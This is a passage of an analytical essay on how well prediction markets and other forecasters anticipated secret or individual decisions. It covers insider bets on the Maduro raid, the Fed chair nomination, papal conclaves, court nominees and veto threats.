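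In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors looked for skilled traders among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026) explains their method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. For each account, they created 10,000 random versions that kept its choice of events, timing and stakes but picked at random which side it took. They called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions. About 3% of accounts passed. Of those that passed on one set of events, 44% passed again on another, compared with roughly 10% of skilled mutual-fund managers in similar studies.

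These few accounts were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer, according to The Jerusalem Post. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the co-authors calls this the wisdom of "the informed minority". But their skill might be in something like reading basketball injury reports quickly, since sport made up 42% of the markets and politics under 8%. Nobody has published a breakdown by subject that would show whether a few accounts also move prices towards the right answer in markets on leaders' decisions. If they do, the number of traders in such a market matters less than whether a few of them can find out what the leader will do.

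The skill test needs a long trading record, so it can't catch someone who bets once on secret information and then stops trading. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a second rule to look for insiders. It flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, stopped afterwards and made at least $1,000. Nechepurenko points out that a curious newcomer who made one good bet during a war scare would fit the same description.

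The flagged accounts' buying predicted final outcomes very strongly, as expected, since an account had to have made money to be flagged. Despite this selection, their trading did not significantly reduce the gap between prices and outcomes.

### The capture of Maduro

Before dawn on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Classified planning had begun by 8 December, according to Nechepurenko. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant who helped to plan the raid, made 13 trades on Polymarket between 27 December and 2 January. The contracts covered questions such as whether Maduro would be out of office by the end of January, and whether US forces would be in Venezuela by then.

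News reports give several figures for the money.

- Cohen (2026), in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, has him winning $400,000. This is a rounded version of the $409,881 profit in the charges.
- Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) puts his stake at $33,934. If the profit figure leaves out the stake, the total payout was about $444,000.
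- Mitts and Ofir describe a wallet called "Burdensome-Mix" that made about $485,000 from $38,500 on the same events.

The last pair of numbers doesn't match the charges, even with the stake added back in. Mitts and Ofir may have counted trades that the prosecutors left out, or the wallet may belong to someone else. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found three suspicious accounts that bet on Maduro's fall, and the main account's profit matches the indictment to the dollar.

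Van Dyke's stake and payout suggest that he paid about 8 cents for each dollar he collected, assuming he held his contracts until they settled. So in the week before the raid, when the planning was well advanced and at least one alleged insider was buying, prices still implied only about an 8% chance that Maduro would be captured. Le's correction for political contracts would have cut that to about 1%, making the forecast worse. One case can't overturn Le's average result, but it shows the danger of applying a correction from elections to a secret military operation.

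The low price may have been reasonable given what outsiders knew. Even insiders couldn't be certain the raid would happen, because armies plan many operations that presidents never order.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to five charges, including commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information. His lawyers argued in October that the bets were gambling and not "swaps", the kind of financial contract that US commodities law covers. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the judge, Margaret Garnett, seemed sceptical. She called the use of classified information the core of the alleged crime and said, "The swap is just part of it." By 1 December the defence was also disputing whether the trial should be held in New York, according to *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (ABC News, 2026).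 *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that jury selection went ahead in Manhattan on 7 December and that the question of whether the contracts are swaps was left for the trial.

### Seventy-one minutes before the news

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Polymarket had a contract on whether the US would strike by that day. A wallet called "Magamyman" made its first purchase 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Its profit was about $553,000, according to Mitts and Ofir. Six newly created wallets together made about $1.2 million, buying at prices as low as 10 cents.

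A 17% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.69, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The price was a forecast of timing as well as intent, since a trader who was sure that Trump would attack in March would have bet against this contract. Still, 17% was a very poor forecast about an hour before the news.

Someone who looked at the price after the insiders finished buying might have seen a much better forecast. This is a general problem with scoring markets on secret decisions. Suppose a contract stays at 10 cents for 30 days, insiders push it to 50 cents in the final hour, and then the attack happens. The final price has a Brier score of 0.25, but the average over all 720 hours is 0.81, which to two decimal places is what it would have been without the insiders.

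Insiders have good reason to wait because, as the Collective points out, a leader can cancel an operation at the last minute. Even someone who has known about a plan for weeks takes less risk by betting late. Eight wallets won longshot bets on the June 2025 strike on Iran, placed mostly in the final hours. Across military markets, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before the market closed. Some of those winners may have reacted quickly to the news, since the Collective counted back from when Polymarket settled each contract, which happens after the event.

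Before those last hours, prices often drift the wrong way. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, studied contracts that asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and where it did happen. The score for each is the share of the price's total move that came before the public could see the event:

(price just before the event − opening price) / (1 − opening price)

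A score of 1 would mean that the price fully reflected the outcome in advance, and a score of 0 that it was no closer to the outcome than at opening. The median score was below zero in all six groups of markets, so prices had typically moved away from the correct outcome.

Much of this drift is rational. Suppose a 30-day contract covers an attack that has a 40% chance of happening overall, with the same chance each day until it happens. If nothing has happened by day 15, the chance of an attack in the remaining time is 1 − √0.6, or about 23%. The price should fall from 40 cents to 23 even though nobody has learned anything about the leader's intentions. If the attack comes the next morning, the score is about −0.3.

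Nechepurenko adjusted for this effect with an estimated hazard rate. For military and corporate events since 2024, the median rose from −0.55 to −0.34, so some of the drift in the wrong direction remained. The evidence is thin, because only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets could be scored, and only 12 of those gave stable results when Nechepurenko shifted the assumed time of the event. Of 32 markets from publicly documented insider cases, only one could be scored. Fourteen of the others could not be scored because words like "strike" and "custody" were too vague to identify the exact time of the event.

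Some outsiders already watch for suspicious bets. The Collective describes trading bots that look for signs of insiders on the blockchain and alert their users to copy the bets. A burst of longshot bets on a strike might be a useful warning for an embassy deciding whether to evacuate its staff tonight, since about half of such bets have won, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast for next month. The copying also makes the signal harder to read, because ten large bets may come from one person who knows something and nine who are copying that person.

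### When the decider can see the price

A published forecast can affect the decision it is about, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. This effect on the decision is called feedback. A president, for example, can look up the odds on Polymarket and react to them, bet on them, or try to prove them wrong.

The people involved may have good reason to react to a market price. If the price of Maduro's capture had jumped to 80 cents on 2 January, his guards could have moved him, and the Americans might have called off the raid. The contract would then have settled at "no", and the 80% forecast would have been recorded as a large error, even if it had been accurate before anyone reacted to it.

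People can most easily bet on their own decisions when the choice does them no harm. Markets on individual politicians attract about $80,000 each on average, and many are bets on whether the politician will say a particular word. The politician could buy "yes" at 10 cents and then say the word. It is hard to believe a president would start a war to win such a bet, because the political stakes are so much larger. An adviser who is asked whether to strike on Friday or Saturday might be more easily swayed by a bet on the date.

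Critics fear that bets like these will drive ordinary traders away and destroy the market. Say an outsider thinks a strike has a 20% chance and offers to sell "yes" contracts. If one buyer in ten is an insider who buys only when the strike is certain, the seller breaks even at

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 cents

If half the buyers are insiders, the seller must charge 60 cents to break even. Other outsiders who think the chance is 20% won't buy at that price, which leaves only the insiders, and then no price below a dollar protects the seller from a loss. Sensible people stop trading, and there is no market price to read. Mitts makes a simpler version of this argument, warning that ordinary customers will avoid a platform known for insider trading.

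So far, outsiders haven't left these markets. In early 2026, military markets overtook election markets as the largest share of Polymarket's political trading, even as newspapers covered the suspicious bets. Trading on prediction markets worldwide reached about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Columbia Law School. Perhaps the losers bet for fun, or think insiders are too rare to worry about. But these markets are young, and outsiders may leave once they have lost enough money.

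Defenders also reply that prices can contain more than public news only because insiders trade. Economists have long valued markets for revealing what scattered individuals know, and a rule that barred the best-informed traders would seem to defeat that purpose. Mitts and Ofir take this argument seriously and weigh it against the theft of government secrets and the losses of those who bet against insiders.

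The defence of insider trading is weaker for forecasting than it sounds. If insiders mostly trade in the last few hours, the price reflects outsiders' best guess for nearly all of a contract's life. Keeping insiders out would therefore reduce accuracy very little a week or a month ahead, and it would make outsiders more willing to trade.

Insiders are hard to keep out of these markets. In March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen secrets and trading by people who can influence the outcome, but it doesn't know who most of its users are. One bill in Congress would bar federal officials and their staff from trading on non-public information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that it would have stopped the cases they describe, since other laws already cover soldiers and the bill doesn't cover foreigners. A stricter bill, the BETS OFF Act, would ban wagers on war, government actions and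 anything that one person could know or control in advance. That would end most of the markets discussed here and any forecasts they provide.

A market price can still be accurate when the person making the decision reads it. Suppose a general has a 60% chance of attacking at a price of zero, and grows more cautious as the price rises because the enemy can see it too. If the chance of an attack is 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the price in dollars, then at 40 cents the chance is 40%, so the price is accurate even though the general has taken it into account.

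This fails if a leader wants to prove the market wrong, and so attacks whenever the price is below 50 cents and holds off otherwise. Every price is then wrong, though 50 cents is the least wrong. There is little sign yet of anyone behaving like this. Nearly all the cases that Mitts and Ofir describe involve people who seem to have known about a decision in advance. The closest to a decision-maker among them is a political candidate whom the US commodities regulator fined for insider trading.

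## Can anyone forecast who will be appointed?

A president has less to hide when filling a job than when planning an air raid, and often talks about the candidates in public for months. People betting on the next chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, heard plenty of such talk in the winter of 2025–26, and much of it misled them.

On 3 December 2025, traders on Kalshi gave Kevin Hassett, who ran the White House's National Economic Council, an 81% chance of being nominated as Fed chair (Ma, 2025, *Kevin vs. Kevin*). Traders on another exchange, ForecastEx, gave him a 90% chance (Torres, 2025, *Next Fed Chair*). On 30 January 2026, Trump announced that he had chosen Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. The table shows Warsh's price on Kalshi over time and the Brier score each price would earn as a forecast of his nomination.

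| Date | Warsh | Who led | Score for Warsh's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | 11% | Hassett, 81% | 0.79 |
| 15 December | 47% | Warsh | 0.28 |
| 25 December | 24% | Probably Hassett | 0.58 |
| 16 January | 60% | Warsh | 0.16 |
| 26 January | 32% | Rick Rieder, 48% | 0.46 |
| 29 January, before the evening | 31% | Probably Rieder | 0.48 |
| 29 January, evening | 81% | Warsh | 0.04 |
| 30 January, before the announcement | Over 95% | Warsh | Under 0.003 |

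Traders had good reasons to back Hassett in early December. Trump had told a cabinet meeting that his list was down to one name, and the other contenders' interviews were suddenly cancelled, according to an article that The Greek Courier (2025) reposted. On 8 December Trump said he had "a pretty good idea" of whom he would nominate, Fortune (2025) noted. He met Warsh on 10 December, and two days later he told the Wall Street Journal that Warsh was at the top of his list. On 15 December CNBC reported that people around the president thought Hassett was too close to him, and Warsh took the lead.

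Trump went on interviewing other people, and Warsh lost his lead, with his odds falling to 24% by Christmas Day. On 16 January Trump saw Hassett in a White House audience and told him, "I actually want to keep you where you are." Warsh's odds jumped to 60%, Santiago (2026) reported on Kalshi's news site.

Ten days later the favourite was Rieder, an executive at the investment firm BlackRock. According to investingLive's *What are the betting odds for various Federal Reserve chairman candidates* (2026), nearly all of his surge rested on one interview and a report that Trump had come away "very impressed". The writer thought the surge was overdone and still preferred Warsh. Torres (2026), in *Rick Rieder for Fed Chair Is Undervalued at 20%*, argued the opposite on 28 January. Warsh led Rieder by 30% to 20% on ForecastEx that day, so the exchanges had different favourites two days before the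 announcement.

On Thursday 29 January, Warsh visited the White House. The economist Justin Wolfers said the sighting alone was "enough evidence for prediction markets" (Kim, *Trump Set to Nominate Warsh as Fed Chair*, 2026). Warsh's chances on Kalshi rose from 31% to 81% that evening (Cross, *Trump Taps Kevin Warsh for Fed Chair as Markets React*, 2026). Press reports that the administration was preparing to nominate him then raised them to 94% (The Block, *Kevin Warsh odds jump to 93% on Polymarket*, 2026). Trump had said earlier in the day that he would reveal his choice the following week. By the evening he was promising it for the next morning and hinting at "somebody that could've been there a few years ago" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says He’ll Announce Fed Chair Pick on Friday Morning*, 2026). Warsh had been a finalist for the same job in 2017.

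Of the prices in the table before that last evening, only the mid-January price beat a constant forecast of 50%. That standard is slightly harsh for a contest with four finalists, but giving each finalist 25% would have scored 0.56 on Warsh, which still beats the traders on 3 December and Christmas Day. Adding up the squared errors on every candidate makes the early December prices look worse, at 1.45 against 0.75 for equal odds. Le's correction for underconfident political prices would have raised Hassett from 81% to 93%.

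Traders may have been right about Trump's intentions in December. Raw Story's *Trump's Fed pick mocked as ‘used car salesman’ by president's own administration*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says senior officials privately called Warsh "finished" during the search. Axios' *Trump to nominate Kevin Warsh as Fed chair* (2026) cites a source close to the process who says Warsh won the president over in several meetings. Such sources tend to flatter the winner, but if this one is right, even an aide who knew exactly what Trump wanted on 3 December would have wrongly bet on Hassett.

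### The conclaves of 2025 and 2013

Cardinals electing a pope give outsiders much less to go on than Trump did. The 133 who met on 7 May 2025 had sworn an oath of secrecy and were cut off from the outside world, and nobody polls cardinals. They also needed a two-thirds majority, or 89 votes, which makes early support a poor guide. A candidate with 50 loyal supporters loses if the other 83 cardinals won't vote for him, and the winner may be someone who was the first choice of few but is acceptable to most. They elected Robert Prevost, an American, on the fourth ballot, on the second day, according to Wikipedia's *2025 conclave*.

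Prevost traded at 1% to 2% before he was elected pope, according to *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope* by Nate Silver, an election forecaster who is a consultant to Polymarket. Silver writes that people bet about $30 million on Polymarket alone. Just after Pope Francis died, the favourites were Pietro Parolin at 37% and Luis Antonio Tagle at 26%, according to Axios' *Papal betting markets put their money on the next Pope* (2025). Neither was above roughly 30% by the start of the conclave. CNN reported that one bettor made a profit of $63,683 by betting a little over $1,000 on Prevost.

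Prevost's price of 1.5% scores 0.97, close to the worst possible for a single candidate. Traders did know something about him, since 1.5% is twice the 0.75% he would have had if all 133 electors were given an equal chance. But their forecast as a whole did worse than equal chances because they backed the wrong favourites. The errors on Prevost and Parolin alone add up to about 1.06, while equal chances would have scored 0.99 across the whole field.

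The white smoke made the forecast worse because it came early, which led traders to assume that a front-runner had won and sent Parolin's price up sharply. Silver thinks the inference was reasonable for anyone who knew who the front-runners were, but the traders didn't. In his account, newspapers named favourites on thin evidence, bettors followed the newspapers, and the resulting prices looked like independent confirmation. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth, told CNN that he expected conclave markets to be among the worst calibrated because there is only one result every decade or two.

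Silver trusts a market more when a lot of money is at stake, when traders know the subject, and when the event repeats often enough for them to learn from their mistakes. The conclave meets none of these conditions. The Fed chair market had far more money in it, $289 million on Polymarket by the last evening according to Kim, and many people in finance knew the candidates well. Traders still gave Warsh only a 39% chance earlier that day.

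A few people did expect Prevost to be elected. Ivereigh writes in *A pope of communion* that he had grown certain of Prevost before the vote and told a television interviewer to "get ready for an American pope". He may misremember how certain he was, but he made the remark on air. A commenter living in Italy told Silver that Italian newspapers had put Prevost among the top four or five, and that some made him the favourite after the first day. If so, anyone who read Italian had access to useful information that the odds on the big exchanges did not reflect.

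Jorge Bergoglio, who became Pope Francis in 2013, began at odds of 55 to 1, which imply a chance of about 1.8%, almost the same as Prevost's. Axios reported that he was 15th in the betting, behind the favourites Angelo Scola and Peter Turkson. These two conclaves suggest that if the odds give the favourite a 30% chance in the next one, the real chance is lower, though two cases are far too few to show that the odds are worthless.

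### Did network analysis predict the pope?

Before the result was known, Soda, Iorio and Rizzo of Bocconi University in Milan published a ranking with Prevost at the top. *In the Network of the Conclave* (2025) maps the ties between cardinals, using public sources such as Vatican directories and records of who had consecrated whom as a bishop, and measures each cardinal's position in the network in three ways. The best known measure, status, is related to Google's original method for ranking web pages. A cardinal has a high status score if he has ties to other cardinals with high scores.

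Before the conclave, the three researchers wrote, "We do not claim to predict the outcome of the Conclave," as quoted in The Faculty Lounge's *Networking The Conclave* (2025). In their analysis, Prevost led on status but not on access to information or the capacity to build alliances. Claims about the study became stronger after he won. SDA Bocconi, the university's business school, wrote that the study had placed him "at the top of three structural indicators", and Scientific American went further with the headline *The Math That Predicted the New Pope*. The researchers still called the work a "descriptive study" in a later abstract.

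The study can't be scored as a forecast because it gave no probabilities, and a reader on 6 May couldn't have known which of its three rankings to trust. It also overlooked Mario Grech. Public Discourse (2025) reports that he won votes despite ranking outside the top 15 on every measure, and attributes his support to travel, handshakes and his work running a synod.

Still, the correct pick is some evidence that the method works. If status in the network had nothing to do with the result, the first name on that list would have had perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of winning. If the method picks the winner even one time in ten, a correct pick was at least five times as likely. But many people published lists of possible popes that spring, and people tend to remember the one that came true. The researchers could test the method by publishing a single ranking, with probabilities, before the next conclave.

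### Supreme Court nominees and running mates

Conclaves may be unusually hard to forecast, and people tell the story of the Fed chair partly because the early favourite lost, so more ordinary choices make a better test. The eight below are a convenience sample of US Supreme Court nominees and vice-presidential running mates between 2005 and 2024 for whom news reports or blogs recorded a price shortly before the announcement. The sample lacks prices for the nominees Harriet Miers, Elena Kagan, Merrick Garland and Ketanji Brown Jackson, and for the running mates Joe Biden, Sarah Palin, Paul Ryan, Mike Pence, Tim Kaine and Kamala Harris.

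| Eventual choice | About a week before | A day before | Favourite a day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Roberts, 2005 | 9% (11 days) | Missing | Missing |
| Samuel Alito, 2005 | Missing | 27% (3 days) | Alito |
| Sonia Sotomayor, 2009 | 30% | 20% | Elena Kagan, 39% |
| Neil Gorsuch, 2017 | Missing | 42% | Thomas Hardiman, 49% |
| Brett Kavanaugh, 2018 | 25% (under two weeks) | Missing | Missing |
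| Amy Coney Barrett, 2020 | 51% (8 days) | 75% | Barrett |
| JD Vance, 2024 | 29% | 68% | Vance |
| Tim Walz, 2024 | Missing | 23% | Josh Shapiro, 68% |

The early figures for Roberts and Kavanaugh are bookmakers' odds, taken from HeraldNet's *Bettors put money on Gonzales* and from Partridge in *Betting on politics*. They run slightly high because bookmakers build in a profit.

Five of the eight have a price from the day before, and it averages 46%. The favourite won two of those five contests. The favourites' prices add up to 2.99, so traders expected about three to win, and one fewer is well within the range of luck. On this small sample the markets weren't obviously overconfident, and their prices mostly reflected uncertainty about who would be appointed.

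An average Brier score can hide large errors about the leading candidates. When traders gave Shapiro a 68% chance and Walz 23%, they were badly wrong about both men. But suppose the market listed 14 candidates and priced the other twelve near zero. The average score across all 14 contracts would be about 0.08, which looks excellent. It would be that low mostly because traders had correctly ruled out people whom hardly anyone expected Harris to pick.

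Prices sometimes became less accurate as the announcement approached. Sotomayor fell from 30% to 20% in the week before Obama chose her, while Kagan surged, according to The Daily Beast's *And Obama's Nominee Is* (2009). An Irish bookmaker had made Sotomayor the favourite earlier in the search, according to Fox News' *Odds on Obama's High Court Pick*. Barrett's odds rose overall. PredictIt, another prediction market, had her at 51% when Ruth Bader Ginsburg died, according to bitcoinlotteryfree's post *President Trump to Announce SCOTUS Nominee Saturday* (2020). Early the next week, bookmakers preferred Barbara Lagoa, at 67%, according to Newsweek's *Amy Coney Barrett Clear Favorite Over Barbara Lagoa*. By the day before the announcement, Barrett was at about 75%, going by the odds in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Betting odds favor Amy Coney Barrett as next Supreme Court justice* (2020).

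Vance's odds of becoming Trump's running mate on prediction markets rose from 29% a week before the announcement (cryptonewz, 2024) to 68% on the eve of it (Fortune, 2024). Three weeks later, traders were similarly confident about Harris's running mate. Mark Kelly was the favorite a week before her choice, but by the Friday it was Shapiro, whom a bookmaker's spokesman called "about as close to a sure thing as we ever see" in Fox Business' *Kamala Harris VP pick*. Shapiro was still at 68% on the Monday morning, according to CoinDesk's *Harris Likely to Pick Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro for Veep, Prediction Markets Say* (2024).

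Then a video circulated of black SUVs outside Walz's home in Minnesota, and his price climbed sharply. MNI's *MN Gov Walz Spikes in Dem VP Betting Market Odds* suggests the video may have caused the rise, because people had noticed similar security around Vance before his selection. That night Walz had a double-digit lead on Polymarket, according to International Business Times' *Who Is Tim Walz, The Current Polymarket Favorite For Harris' VP* (2024). But the next morning, the day of the announcement, Shapiro led again in MNI's average of four exchanges, by 54.1% to 41.5%.

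### Do these markets know more than the newspapers?

In 2005, while George W. Bush was choosing a replacement for Sandra Day O'Connor, the law professor Orin Kerr asked whether anyone could forecast the nominee. In *Tradesports and Supreme Court Nominations*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that the decision was Bush's alone, and that neither Bush nor his few confidants were likely to be betting on it. The people who were betting got their ideas from newspapers and blogs, so Kerr argued that the price on the betting exchange Tradesports could only reflect the common wisdom.

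The trading on 19 July mostly bears him out. In the early afternoon the last trade on Edith Clement was at 88%, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *According to Tradesports betting, Bush will choose Edith Clement*, although the highest bid by then was 60 cents. By 5:50pm Edith Jones was the favourite. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trading in Roberts Futures at Tradesports* (2005) puts Roberts at 1% at 5:55pm, 10% at 6:34 and 30% at 6:48. He took the lead for good at 7:40, about six minutes before the Associated Press named him. Kerr pointed out that a blogger had predicted Roberts at 5:24, half an hour before his price moved.

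Kerr's colleague Jim Lindgren replied in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Response to Orin on Tradesports* that combining the common wisdom and putting a number on it is useful in itself. A reader of that day's headlines would have expected Clement but not known how sure to be. Both men have a point, but a number helps only if it is sensible, and anyone who relied on that last trade at 88% would have been better off without one. Kerr's assumption that nobody with inside knowledge bets looks less safe after the trades on Maduro's capture.

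A crowd that knows the field may forecast better than one that follows rumours. Blackman, a law professor, ran a forecasting game for people who follow the Supreme Court. *USA Today Profiles FantasySCOTUS Prediction Market* (Blackman, 2017) reports that its players ranked Gorsuch first of 22 candidates from early December 2016, nearly two months before Trump chose him, and had correctly picked Kagan in 2010. On PredictIt, where players bet money, Hardiman led Gorsuch by 49% to 42% on the evening before the announcement. Hot Air's *Prediction time* (2017) argued that even those odds understated Hardiman's chances, since "all the tea leaves" pointed his way. Gorsuch edged ahead only late that night, according to Above the Law (2017).

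Two correct picks, reported by the game's own organiser, are weak evidence. Washingtonian's *SCOTUS Watch* (2010) shows that Kagan was also Intrade's favourite three days before her nomination, so Gorsuch is the only pick here that gives the players a real advantage over bettors. Still, lawyers could plausibly do well, because a president choosing a judge wants certain qualifications and a certain legal philosophy, which specialists can assess from published opinions. Much less of what makes a good running mate can be assessed from written records.

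Some decision-makers try to mislead forecasters. Crossing Wall Street's *Did the Political Markets Fail* points out that John McCain sent false signals before choosing Sarah Palin in 2008, including a public show of interest in Joe Lieberman. The evening before the announcement, bettors were moving from Mitt Romney to Tim Pawlenty, according to the Princeton Election Consortium. The Consortium also says that markets had correctly made Joe Biden the favourite for Obama's ticket, whereas The Daily Beast says that traders largely missed Biden until the last minute. Neither source dates the prices it refers to, so the two accounts could both be true.

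### Will the Senate confirm the choice?

Forecasting gets much easier once the president has named someone. Less than two hours before the news broke, Roberts had a 1% chance of the nomination. The day after, a contract on his confirmation opened at 81, according to Fortune's *Making a market in almost anything* (2005). The Senate confirmed him.

Warsh's selection was also harder to forecast than his confirmation. Just after his nomination, Kalshi's traders gave him an 82% chance of confirmation before June, according to Cross. The Senate confirmed him on 13 May by 54 votes to 45, Roll Call's *Warsh confirmed to lead Federal Reserve* (2026) reported. The traders' 82% forecast, made three and a half months ahead, earns a Brier score of 0.03. Their forecasts of his selection were that accurate only in the last few hours. The number of confirmation votes was harder to forecast than the outcome.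 Polymarket's traders thought exactly 52 was the most likely number, at 39%.

Confirmation has better base rates because the Senate votes on the same yes-or-no question each time and nearly always confirms. After voting down John Tower as defense secretary in 1989, it didn't reject another cabinet nominee before Trump returned to office in 2025, though several withdrew. Presidents avoid nominating people who can't be confirmed, senators announce their intentions, and everyone knows which party has the majority. No comparable rate exists for whether a president will prefer Warsh to Rieder, because past presidents chose from different candidates and the same president has made the choice only a few times.

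Forecasters could use this base rate in 2025. Good Judgment Open's *How many of President Trump's nominations for Cabinet positions will "fail"* (2024) covered 22 posts and counted withdrawals as failures. Only Elise Stefanik's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations failed, and the crowd's final forecast was a 71% chance of one failure. On a similar Metaculus question, *How many of Donald Trump's appointments to the cabinet* (2024), the correct answer was also one, and forecasters gave it a 76.6% chance.

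These numbers are less impressive than they look. Good Judgment Open's figure is from late May, when the question closed, and Trump had already withdrawn Stefanik's nomination in March. The Metaculus figure also appears to be late. Metaculus gave its community a score of 49.6, on a scale where equal odds on all eleven possible answers score 0 and certainty in the right one scores 100. If that score covers the whole time the question was open, the crowd gave the right answer an average probability of only about 30%.

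An average of 30% would still have been respectable. Suppose each of the 22 nominations has an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that exactly one fails is then

22 × 0.05 × 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.37

and the chance that none does is 0.32. So even a forecaster with the right base rate couldn't have been confident about the total. The individual nominees were a different matter. Saying 95% for every one of them would have earned an average Brier score of 0.04, with one large error on Stefanik and 21 tiny ones.

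The base rate stops helping when a particular nominee gets into trouble. After Christine Blasey Ford accused Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault, the betting price on his confirmation fell to 26 cents in late September 2018. It was back at 90 cents by 4 October, according to Fortune's *He’ll Be Justice Kavanaugh on Monday If Betting Line Is Right* (2018). The outcome depended on a handful of undecided senators, and the Senate confirmed him on 6 October.

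Traders did better with Harriet Miers, whom Bush nominated in October 2005 to widespread complaints from his own party. On 22 October a contract on her confirmation cost 30 cents. Another, which counted only if the Senate actually voted, put the chance of her getting at least 50 votes at 68%. Crossing Wall Street's *Will Harriet Miers Be Withdrawn* combined the two. If confirmation requires both a vote and a win, the chance of a vote was

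0.30 / 0.68 ≈ 0.44

which left a 56% chance that the nomination would never get that far. She withdrew five days later.

The threat to Warsh's nomination came from one Republican senator, Thom Tillis, who sat on the committee handling it. Tillis vowed to block any Fed nominee until the Justice Department had finished investigating Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair, over the cost of renovating the bank's headquarters. Polymarket's traders put the chance of outright rejection at 18%. In April the department ended its criminal inquiry and Tillis stopped blocking the nomination, according to Treasury & Risk's *Senate confirms Warsh to lead Fed in narrowest ever vote* (2026). Tillis had stated his condition publicly and stuck to it, so forecasters had to predict whether the Justice Department would back down.

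## Can anyone forecast whether a bill will be signed or vetoed?

In theory, a veto is much easier to forecast than a nomination. Once a bill reaches a governor's desk, a forecaster knows who will decide, what the options are and when the deadline falls. The forecaster only has to work out what the governor wants, and can look back over thousands of earlier decisions.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed 931 (14%) of the 6,641 bills that reached him from 2019 to 2025, according to *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* by Micheli, a lobbyist and law professor. His yearly veto rate ranged from 7.9% in 2021 to 16.5% in 2019. In 2026, his last session, Newsom signed 1,040 bills and vetoed 120, according to Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026). Including that session lowers his overall veto rate to 13.5%.

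Other governors have had different veto rates. Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed 26.5% of his bills, and Capitol Weekly's *Capitol Briefs* reports a range of 1% to 35% over the past four decades. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and anyone who applies his 14% rate to his successor could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Giving every bill sent to Newsom a 14% chance of a veto would have produced a Brier score of 0.12, hardly better than the 0.14 from giving every bill a zero chance. To do better, a forecaster has to find something that distinguishes the bills he vetoed from the ones he signed. Late bills are slightly more likely to be vetoed. CalMatters reported that in 2024 he vetoed about 18% of the nearly 1,000 bills that legislators passed in the session's final days, compared with nearly 16% of all bills.

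The party of a bill's author hardly matters. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed about 16% of Democrats' bills and 15% of Republicans' bills over 2024 and 2025, calculated from percentages in Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions*. He presumably agrees with Democrats more often, but they control the legislature, so the Republican bills that pass are usually ones that few people oppose.

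### How much does a threat tell?

Presidents often announce in advance what they will do with a bill. The White House sends Congress written statements about pending bills, and some threaten a veto. The stronger threats state that the president intends to veto the bill, while the weaker ones state that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* tracks what happened after these threats, excluding those on annual spending bills.

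| Who made the threat | Threats | Bill never reached the desk | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 24 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Bush's advisers | 94 | 77 | 16 | 1 |
| Obama | 43 | 34 | 4 | 5 |
| Obama's advisers | 186 | 167 | 17 | 2 |

When a threatened bill reached the president, he was much more likely to veto it if the threat was worded as his own rather than his advisers'. Bush vetoed seven of the eight bills he had threatened in his own name, but only one of the 17 his advisers had threatened. Obama vetoed five of nine and two of 19. Together, they carried out 71% of their own threats and 8% of their advisers'.

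The table counts threats, so a bill that drew two threats appears twice. The seven threats that Bush carried out seem to have involved only four bills, and Obama's five also involved four. If each bill they signed drew only one threat, the two presidents vetoed eight of the 13 threatened bills, or 62%. A threat is still a strong signal of a veto, though the sample is tiny.

The difference between the two kinds of threat is deliberate, and a president who attributes a threat to "senior advisers" keeps the option of signing the bill. Kernell (2005), in *Introduction*, the preface to a collection of 937 written threats, reports that the White House approves every threat before it goes out, even one in a cabinet secretary's name. Some drafts reached the White House with a blank where the president's staff would fill in who was making the threat.

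Veto threats can also be bluffs. By Kernell's count, which includes spending bills, George W. Bush issued 32 threats in 2003 and 2004, when his own party controlled Congress, and he vetoed nothing. Threats are easy to miss, too. In 1991 and 1992, the Associated Press covered fewer than half of the threatened bills that Kernell found.

The 71% applies only to bills that have reached the president's desk. On the day a president threatened a veto, the chance of one was 12 in 67, or 18%, because three-quarters of the threatened bills never reached the desk. So the right forecast for a bill might rise from 18% in March to 71% in June because Congress has passed it, even if nobody has learned anything new about the president.

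A president who makes no threat may still veto a bill. Bush and Obama vetoed 12 bills each, about half of them without a written threat. (The Congressional Research Service gives both six and seven as the number of Bush's vetoes that followed a written threat.) Bush had opposed three of the bills he vetoed without a threat in written statements, while Obama had issued no statement on any of his. The count excludes spoken threats, which may have preceded some of these vetoes.

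### Bills that never arrive

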